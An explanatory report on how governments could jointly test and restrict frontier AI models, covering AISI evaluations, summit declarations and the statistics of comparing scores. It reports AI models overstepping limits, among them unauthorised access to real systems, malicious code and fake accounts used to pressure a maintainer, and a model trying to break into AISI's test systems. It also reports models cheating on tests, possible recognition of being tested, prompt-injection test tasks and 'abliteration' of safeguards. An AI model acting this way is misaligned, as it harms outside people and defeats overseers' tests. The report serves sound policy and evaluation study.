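# How governments could jointly measure and control frontier AI

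## What would it mean for governments to govern frontier AI together?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given moment, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a few companies can afford to build them, but people almost everywhere can use them, and some of their abilities are dangerous. In international governance of frontier AI, states try to deal with those dangers together by finding out what the models can do, passing the findings to officials who can act on them, and limiting access to the most harmful abilities.

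### Models, weights and borders

A developer trains a model by running huge quantities of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units and adjusting the strength of the connections between them. These strengths are numbers called the model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model is a set of computer files, and anyone with a copy can run it on far less hardware than it took to make.

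With a closed-weight model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests over the internet. The company can then refuse some requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Bengio and colleagues see large benefits in this for research and for people with few resources, but they also warn that users can remove the safeguards more easily and can run the model where nobody is monitoring it, and that the developer cannot take the weights back.

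A model built in one country can therefore cause harm in another. A criminal abroad can misuse it through an ordinary account, a spy can steal the weights, or the developer can publish them worldwide. Hackers who use the model can also target victims in any country. Harm can also occur without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during hacking tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

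Keeping a model closed also delays the spread of its abilities for only a limited time. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimates that a newer open model, GLM-5.3, lags by six to seven months. So if one government persuades one company to keep a model with a new hacking ability closed, the rest of the world can expect to download something similar in roughly half a year.

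### What the tests measure, and who runs them

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm, such as advanced hacking, help with biological weapons, or acting beyond human control. A capability evaluation is a structured test for such an ability. For example, to test whether a model can take over a company's computer network without human help, AISI built a simulated network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

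AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no defenders watching it and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Tests of later models on a harder simulation, Zero Energy, give part of the answer. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the company's GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

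AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' hacking safeguards off. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whereas public users of the released product also encounter refusals and filters. Governments need to measure capability without safeguards because safeguards sometimes fail and offer little protection once a hostile user has the model's weights.

An independent evaluator is an organisation outside both the developer and the government, such as METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models. METR's involvement helped uncover one of the four Anthropic incidents before it had read anything. Anthropic had found the other three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. It found the fourth while assembling transcripts to share with METR, in a batch that the search had missed. However, independent evaluators depend on what developers choose to show them. Ho (2026),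 in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, had to judge Mythos Preview from the public evidence.

AISI is a government AI institute, a public body that tests advanced AI, within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then, from June 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The centre tests for hacking, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers (NIST, *Center for Advancing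 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). In July 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of a Chinese model's hacking ability (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

### Measuring, sharing and controlling access

Governing frontier AI together would mean measuring what models can do, sharing the findings, and controlling access to dangerous capabilities. The later tasks depend on the earlier ones.

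Suppose two governments want to hold back any model that can take over a company network unaided. To do this together, both need to know which models qualify, but at first only the developer and perhaps one institute will know. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that without this information, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. For the same reason, the paper recommends that governments track progress abroad as well as at home.

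Sharing results is of little use if the same score means different things in different countries. On The Last Ones, models kept getting further as AISI let them use more tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), up to its limit of 100 million. An institute that stopped at 10 million could in good faith have reported that the same models were less capable, and its government might have seen no reason to act. The effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and two results are hard to compare unless it was similar for both.

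Government AI institutes have begun working on this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links institutes from nine countries and the European Union. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces the Network's first guidance document, which covers elicitation, the settings used to run a model during a test, and the criteria for scoring it.

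Governments that agree on a model's test score may still disagree about how dangerous the model is. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. *The Closing Window* says that officials therefore struggle to translate a benchmark result into a level of risk, and struggle even more to draw a clear red line.

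Governments can avoid parts of this sequence. A government can restrict a model alone, using evidence it doesn't share. Governments can also attach duties to the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate before the model exists. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, favours this as a starting point, because officials often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. But computation is a proxy for ability, and Belfield concedes that the approach would be much less appealing if better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Governments that rely on this approach would also have to count operations in the same way and tell one another the totals. It postpones the need for capability tests, but I don't expect it to remove the need for shared information.

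*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares national readiness on six dimensions, finds that countries have so far made the most progress in institutions and organisation. They lag behind in technical evaluation and in verification, the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it.

### An imaginary model

Suppose a company in country A finishes training a closed-weight model, Heron, that can break into a reasonably well-defended network in an afternoon. The company's own testers discover this first. An independent evaluator then repeats the tests with whatever access the company grants, followed by country A's government institute. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) recommends these three layers of testing, and gives government expertise and sensitive data as reasons for the third. The institute of country B, an ally, would also like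 to run the tests under the same settings, but it can do so only if the company, and probably government A, agrees.

Country A's institute now has a finding, but not everyone needs the same amount of detail about it. Ministers need the conclusion. The cyber security agencies of A and B need to know what kinds of system Heron can break into and how fast, and the software's makers need the exact flaws to fix them. Hardly anyone needs the full record of the attacks. In advice to evaluators that AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues for being open about a test's purpose and method while withholding such things as hacking datasets and ways around safeguards. Even allies need some trust to share this information, because anyone who knows which systems Heron can break into could use that knowledge to choose targets.

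Then someone has to decide who may use Heron. A complete ban would keep it from attackers but also from allied defenders, who need the same abilities that justify restricting it. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes this dilemma and proposes a form of staged access, in which national cyber security agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders, including those in allied countries, would keep their access even when the general public had none. The company would vet users day to day. Government A could ask it to do this, or order it to if A's law allows. Government B has no authority over a company in A, but it can regulate what that company sells on B's territory and bargain with A for places on the list of approved users.

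Five months later, a developer in country C publishes the weights of a model that hacks as well as Heron. The restrictions on Heron now do little good, since an attacker can download the other model. A and B have gained five months in which their defenders could fix flaws. Only C's government could have prevented the publication, and it had not taken part in the tests, received a warning or agreed to any limit.

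### Forms of agreement

Whether C would have had any obligations to others depends on the kind of agreement it had joined. The least binding kind is a political statement, in which leaders declare a common view without accepting any legal duty. On 22 September 2026, the Dutch government published one from the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a statement doesn't make testing mandatory, but it makes opposing mandatory testing later more awkward for a signatory.

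Voluntary standards are more detailed but no more binding. They describe how a developer or tester can do something well but don't require it. The Network's guidance is one example. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) announces work of the same kind, in which the institute offers its expertise and says it does not want to impose requirements on developers. Voluntary standards can still become binding if a legislature writes them into law or a large buyer writes them into its contracts.

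A binding treaty creates duties under international law only for the states that join it. Because most of the conduct at issue here is by companies, each member would usually have to pass or amend its own laws to carry the treaty out. If C had joined a treaty against publishing the weights of models like Heron, A and B could have accused it of a breach, but they would still have needed a way to find out in time.

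For that reason, some proposals add a body with its own staff and powers, which might inspect data centres, certify national rules or decide when a restriction begins. Such a body is usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In Belfield's version, an international AI agency would monitor national regulation, and a second agreement would stop states without certified rules from importing advanced chips. An adverse finding by the agency would then have consequences for a country, which criticism from its neighbours might not.

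A legally binding agreement does not guarantee results. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites the International Health Regulations, which require states to prepare for and report disease outbreaks, and notes that countries' capacity to do so has lagged behind their commitments.

### How much authority, and with whom

The main disagreement is over how much authority governments should pool, and with whom. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that binding global coordination is unrealistic while rival states distrust one another. It proposes starting with bilateral arrangements, such as those between the United States and the UK, and tiered sharing of sensitive information. Belfield would also start with allies and existing institutes, but as steps towards an agency and a treaty that might take decades to build. A slow start is a problem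 because models are improving quickly. Between April and December 2026, they went from beating a weakly defended network in three out of ten attempts to beating a much harder one in every completed run.

Choosing partners is at least as difficult. The Network includes the United States but not China, yet the open-weight models in the AISI and Epoch AI comparisons all come from Chinese companies. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found the two countries moving further apart. American membership is also limited, since CAISI's tasks include guarding American technology against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. Allies could start pooling authority soon, but their rules would not cover country C. An agreement that did cover it would require them to share sensitive findings and some control with a rival.

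## What have governments agreed so far?

Since 2023, governments have issued a series of joint political statements and plans on frontier AI, none of them legally binding. The United States and China have both signed several, but those texts contain few specific promises. Neither country has signed the two most detailed texts of 2026, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris Declaration.

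### The summits, 2023 to 2026

The UK hosted the first of a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Dawn's *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit*, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed on an "urgent need to understand and collectively manage potential risks" but took on no specific duties. The summit's more practical results were a deal to vet companies' models before release and an agreement to convene a global panel of experts, inspired by the UN's climate panel, according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. The panel agreement led to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues.

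South Korea's science minister said in a UK government press release that 27 nations and the EU had agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 that the goals of AI governance were safety, innovation and inclusion. The minister also promised closer cooperation among national AI safety institutes, which later formed the Network. At the same summit, AI companies made voluntary promises called the Frontier Safety Commitments.

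The Paris summit of February 2025 drew political leaders, officials and company heads from more than 30 countries, according to the Norwegian government's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris*. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, attended, but neither the United States nor the UK signed the closing statement.

After the New Delhi summit in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations endorsed a declaration calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities across countries. The number of signatory countries had tripled since Bletchley, but their duties were no firmer.

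The UN has also worked on AI governance. Its timeline of recent efforts begins in 2023, when the Secretary-General's advisory body called for global governance of AI. In 2024, member states adopted the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, which the UN treats as its mandate for this work. In June 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm". None of these steps gives the UN the power to test or restrict AI models.

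### The G7 and the G20

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met to discuss AI at Evian, France, in 2026. In November, the signatories of the Paris Declaration listed that meeting among the efforts that had helped prepare for cooperation, but they cited no commitment from it. They also listed the G7's earlier Hiroshima process, which had produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

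The G20 also includes China, India, Russia and other large economies. The US Department of Commerce and the White House science office hosted its innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. On the first day, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that, according to a White House official, Washington would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies.

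The G20 ministers agreed on a text, which the host announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). According to the trade publication MeriTalk, it covers six areas: innovation policy, the use of AI in public services, workforce development, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. The ministers favour "sector-specific, risk-based approaches". TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) adds that all members backed principles favouring existing regulators over new ones, and rules based on demonstrated harms over rules based on hypothetical risks. A Jiji Press story, Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026), says the ministers called on countries to refrain from regulation that would hinder innovation by companies. The text states a shared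 preference, and any member can still regulate as it likes.

In practice, this approach protects national sovereignty. Existing regulators of banks, medicines or aircraft mostly answer to national governments, so preferring them lets each country decide how strict to be. The approach has some merit because these regulators already have staff, legal powers and knowledge of their industries, but it suits frontier models poorly. A general-purpose model that can break into company networks doesn't belong to any single sector. Capability evaluations are also meant to find dangers before they cause harm, while a rule about demonstrated harms might force a regulator to wait for an attack before acting.

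China joined the consensus but has a different view of who should set the rules. According to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, told the meeting that China supports the UN as the main channel for AI standards. Jiang also defended open-source development as a way to narrow the digital divide between countries. This position would make it hard to persuade China to accept limits on publishing model weights.

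Less than a year earlier, in November 2025, G20 leaders had issued a declaration with a different emphasis at a summit in South Africa that the United States boycotted. According to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 leaders adopted declaration in South Africa summit*, the declaration's requirements for AI include safety, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and the leaders recognised a role for the UN. The host evidently has a good deal of influence over what the G20 stresses, which matters because the UK takes over the presidency in 2027.

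### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, less than three weeks after Chapel Hill, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for much closer oversight. Its signatories point to recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives their three requests, each to a different group:

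1. Companies should develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and qualified evaluators should have "sufficient access to assess risks".
2. Governments and regional organisations should "further develop and coordinate common standards" and strengthen transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They should also make sure that every part of the world can draw on scientific capacity, expert knowledge and evaluation it can trust.
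3. UN member states should "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

There were 20 signatory countries at the launch, although news reports have given the number as 21. The published list has 22 names. One is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and two are Finnish, because both the president and the prime minister signed. The other 19 are from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's President Stubb also counts 20 countries in his office's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

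The figure of 21 comes from Stanciuc, who wrote a day later about leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission. The list has 21 national signatories, so someone most likely counted Finland twice. Another country may instead have joined overnight, since the Call was still open for endorsement.

The leaders address their request for mandatory testing to companies and don't promise to legislate for it. Most of the companies with the strongest models are American, and the United States did not sign. Neither did China, the UK, France, Japan or India. The signatories could still make testing a condition of sale in their own markets, and the EU's market is large enough for that to matter.

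The leaders ask UN members only to explore the idea of an international institution. Stubb went a little further in the announcement, encouraging them to take steps towards having such institutions. Several of the governments behind this request, including those of Australia, Canada and Germany, had just joined the G20 consensus in favour of existing regulators. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a body that sets standards and convenes states need not regulate any company. They would be harder to reconcile if the body gained powers of inspection.

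The Call covers measurement well and incident reporting in outline. Its references to access concern evaluators' access to models and all countries' access to expertise and the benefits of AI. It contains no request about keeping dangerous abilities away from attackers.

The UN Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September, two days after the launch. Unlike the other forums here, the Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member. However, any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. The signatories of the Paris Declaration later cited the meeting as groundwork for cooperation but mentioned no resolution.

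### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the most detailed of these texts. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. France, Japan and the UK had not joined the Call in September. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The declaration appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

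The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want shared technical standards and testing tools that keep up with the models, especially for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of human control. They expect the Network to help make methods and results comparable. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results.

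The repository would help a country with no institute of its own learn how others test. But the findings governments most need to exchange, such as which kinds of system a model can break into, are usually sensitive, and the promise to publish excludes sensitive findings. The declaration's section on early warning covers some of these. The signatories commit to information sharing, incident reporting and rapid alerts. They see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in passing on timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI systems, and other advance signs of severe harm. This information could go from companies to governments, between governments or between companies. The signatories say only that they see value in exploring whether a new mechanism for sharing it would help. Governments also commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers.

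The declaration covers companies' own conduct in more detail than the Call does. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use, when a rule about testing before release might come too late. Their promise to support independent evaluation is looser, because it applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must fit "existing practices and arrangements", which a reluctant company could read as permission to go on as before.

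The shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models. The developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", which alters the weights so the model stops refusing requests. They say it is important to address that danger while keeping the benefits of open-weight development, but they don't say what a developer should do before publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

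The declaration is not a treaty, although the signatories often use the word "commit". It has no deadlines, penalties or procedure for checking whether they keep their promises. Much of its force would have to come from national law, because the signatories commit to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based, didn't sign. British or French authorities would have less power over a model that one of those companies is still training in the United States.

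Even so, when officials in other governments, such as the British or Canadian, ask OpenAI for a list of known risks, they can now point to the company's signature on the declaration. Three days after the Paris meeting, the UK and Norway issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers AI security, international governance, computing power and defence.

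### The plan for a Manchester Compact

The UK has the most ambitious plan for 2027. Before the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told reporters that Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a worldwide agreement on AI. He argued that Britain could be an "honest broker" because it has relationships with the EU, the United States and China, as well as the expertise of AISI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham wants the UK to use its G20 presidency*). Burnham said he did not want to be a "doom-monger" and would assure President Trump that Britain's approach was measured. Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but has called warnings of existential danger a hoax.

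By the end of November, Burnham's tone was more urgent. On the 29th, AISI's two directors briefed him on AI systems that help to build their successors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Some of their evidence comes from the companies. According to the summary in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI was leading 26 percent of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents through almost six eight-hour days of work each working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Without human help, the agents completed nearly half of the research tasks that lasted several hours.

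The directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for making sure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend", according to the letter as quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). They also see no reliable evidence that today's safety and security techniques would work on more capable systems. The Prime Minister's Office published the letter on 30 November, the day Burnham appeared before a parliamentary committee and proposed an agreement called the Manchester Compact. He also told the committee that AI seemed to have assisted a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry.

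The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four principles, or "guardrails", for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, because developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
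- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

These are aims for a negotiation, and no other government has agreed to them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham wants a deal in 2027. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could give those without their own testers a reason to join.

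Judging by the letter, the principle about human control looks very hard to meet. If nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, a government can't honestly promise that its companies' models will. A workable version would have to concentrate on the second half of the principle, which is about noticing when a model goes wrong and being able to stop it. The letter also shows a gap in any agreement that relies on testing before release. A company can use a new model for its own research months before releasing it, so an agreement about self-improving AI would have to cover models in internal use.

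Burnham will also need the consent of governments that backed the American position at Chapel Hill. The four principles create no new regulator, which may make them easier for the US government to accept. Independent checks could become the main obstacle to agreement if the negotiators try to settle who appoints the experts and what a company must show them.

### Measuring, sharing and controlling access

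The texts of 2026 differ in how far they deal with each task.

| Text | Measuring what models can do | Sharing the findings | Controlling access |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration (February) | Voluntary pooling of research capabilities | No concrete commitment | No concrete commitment |
| G20 ministers' statement (2 September) | Technical standards are one of its six areas | Not one of its six areas | Not one of its six areas |
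| Call for Control (21 September) | Testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards | Shared reporting of serious incidents | No request; a possible institution would convene states at capability thresholds |
| Paris Declaration (9 November) | Common evaluation framework and standards | Published findings, a shared repository, incident reports and alerts | Shutdown by the developer; a general concern about removed safeguards |
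| Manchester Compact (planned for 2027) | Checks by independent experts | Openness about risks and quick incident reports | An aim of keeping AI from bad actors, with no stated method |

Controlling access is by far the least covered task. If a company finished a model like the imaginary Heron tomorrow, these texts would give its government and its allies some common ground on testing it and reporting what it did. They would not settle which foreign defenders could use it, who would approve them, or whether a developer elsewhere could publish the weights of an equally dangerous model. One likely reason is that restrictions have more obvious losers. Most governments give up little by adopting a shared testing method, whereas a limit on access takes sales from a company, or a useful tool from a country that expected to have it.

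## How can several governments measure the same model and trust the result?

A frontier model's test score depends partly on the tasks, tools, working time and definition of success that the testers choose, so two competent institutes can test the same model and report different results. Governments can still rely on one another's tests if their institutes record these choices, use enough tasks to tell a real difference from chance, and can rerun one another's work. Institutes already have workable methods for testing hacking ability, but they still disagree about what a good test for loss of human control would look like.

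### From a feared harm to a score

Suppose institutes in countries A and B both get access to Heron, the imaginary hacking model. Their ministers want to know whether it is dangerous, but testers need a narrower question. Institute A might test whether Heron can take over a company network by itself, while institute B might test how much it helps an unskilled criminal. A model can be good at one and poor at the other, yet both institutes would say they had measured its hacking ability. The Network (NAAIMES for short) issued guidance in July 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start and state what the definition leaves out.

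Each institute then needs tasks, and most will begin with ready-made sets of problems called public benchmarks. With a public benchmark, B can rerun exactly what A ran. But the answers may be in Heron's training data, in which case Heron will score higher than it would on unseen problems. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces that risk but makes scores harder to compare, because the institute can't give its tasks to everyone who wants to check its score. Also, if a benchmark is so easy that every strong model solves nearly all of it, Heron will look no more capable than its rivals.

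Differences in elicitation can affect results even more. Too little effort makes a model look weaker than it is, but an institute can also overestimate Heron by tuning its instructions, tools and computing time on the tasks it uses for the final score. The Network's guidance therefore suggests dividing the tasks into a handful for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent that nobody looks at until the final run. Two institutes that use identical instructions may still be testing slightly different systems, because companies that host a model sometimes compress its weights or limit how much text it can take in at once.

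Internet access is another choice of this kind. AISI used to give models live access in hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used that access against people outside the test, submitting malicious code to a software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found no real-world harm. The model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that AISI's scores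 from before and after the pause may not be comparable, since a model may do better when it can look things up freely.

Two institutes can report different scores for the same model even when each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, as when the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Suppose Heron solves such a task on half its attempts. Institute A reports the average, 50 percent. Institute B allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works, so Heron is almost certain to pass. A's figure describes how reliable the model is, and B's describes what a patient attacker could get out of it.

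Written answers are harder to mark, and institutes often use another language model as the judge. Models also cheat, for example by finding solutions online or in files left in the test environment. An institute that misses the cheating will record a success where one that catches it records a failure. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimum figures because its monitor may miss cases. A set-up error made one hacking test impossible to solve, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

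A score of 10 percent may be strong or weak, depending on how people do on the same tasks. If A compares Heron with professional security testers and B compares it with students, A may report that Heron does worse than humans while B reports that it does better. A sound comparison also needs a fair number of people, and experts who will spend days on a test are expensive. For long tasks, institutes may have to rely on an estimate of human performance, such as AISI's 20 hours for The Last Ones.

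The final step is to judge the risk from the score, and the Network's guidance explicitly leaves out how to interpret results. Organisations that have studied the same events can interpret them differently. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic each investigated, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about whether that is because training improved or because the models recognised they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A government has much less reason to relax if it suspects the models recognised the test than if it credits the training.

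### When is a gap between two scores real?

Suppose institute A records 30 successes in 50 tasks (60 percent) and institute B records 22 in 50 (44 percent), a gap of 16 percentage points. Before looking for a difference in method, the institutes should work out how large a gap chance alone could produce.

If each institute drew its tasks at random from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary from one draw to another, is

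√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 50) ≈ 0.099, or about 10 points.

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap. Here it runs from about −3 to +35 points, so the institutes' results are compatible with no difference or a very large one. With 400 tasks each and the same success rates, the interval narrows to about 9 to 23 points. Chance is then a poor explanation for the gap, though the interval does not show whose method was better. The institutes should then compare their token limits, tools and scoring rules.

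The advice to keep most tasks for tuning makes small benchmarks even less informative. An institute that starts with 50 tasks and sets aside 30 percent for the final run has 15 for that run. If both institutes do this and get roughly the same success rates, the margin of error on the difference between their rates grows to about 35 percentage points either way. The Network's guidance treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and suggests calculating in advance how many tasks a test needs.

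Institutes can learn more from the same 50 tasks if they exchange results task by task. Suppose A's run solved every task that B's did, plus eight more. If the two set-ups were equally effective, all eight differences would favour the same run only about once in 128 times. Now suppose A's run solved 18 tasks that B's missed, and B's solved 10 that A's missed. The totals are still 30 and 22, but chance could easily explain the gap. A government that receives only the two percentages cannot tell which case it has.

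### The Network's joint tests

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that they adopted the present name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, and that the UK became coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety". AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the Network has refocused on the science behind evaluation.

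*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint testing exercises. In the November 2024 pilot, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how well their testing tools worked together. According to the Network, they documented their methods so that they could discuss how differences in method affected the results.

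Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which tested whether evaluations work equally well across languages. The Network presented the findings in Paris in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. These tests used conversations, and the best safety scores were close to 99 percent.

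The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked outright for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the agent began an innocent job and came across a file with planted instructions to send away the user's money or private data. A third group was easy to mishandle, such as a request to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

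Model A, a larger closed-weight model, passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46 percent. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed between 14 and 35 percent and averaged 23 percent. Each model ran only once per language, and with 156 tasks, chance alone could move a score near the middle of the range by about 8 points either way. The low scores also overstate how dangerous the agents were, because on the tasks that were easy to mishandle, an agent failed if it couldn't use its tools competently as well as if it did something unsafe. In English, agents failed about 30 percent of the harmless tasks.

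Marking caused much of the disagreement. One judge model's pass-or-fail verdicts differed from those of human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of the tasks, and the other's differed on 23 to 41 percent. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, except in Mandarin, where both were stricter. In one case, the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the task as harmless. In others, an agent started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question. The annotators failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete.

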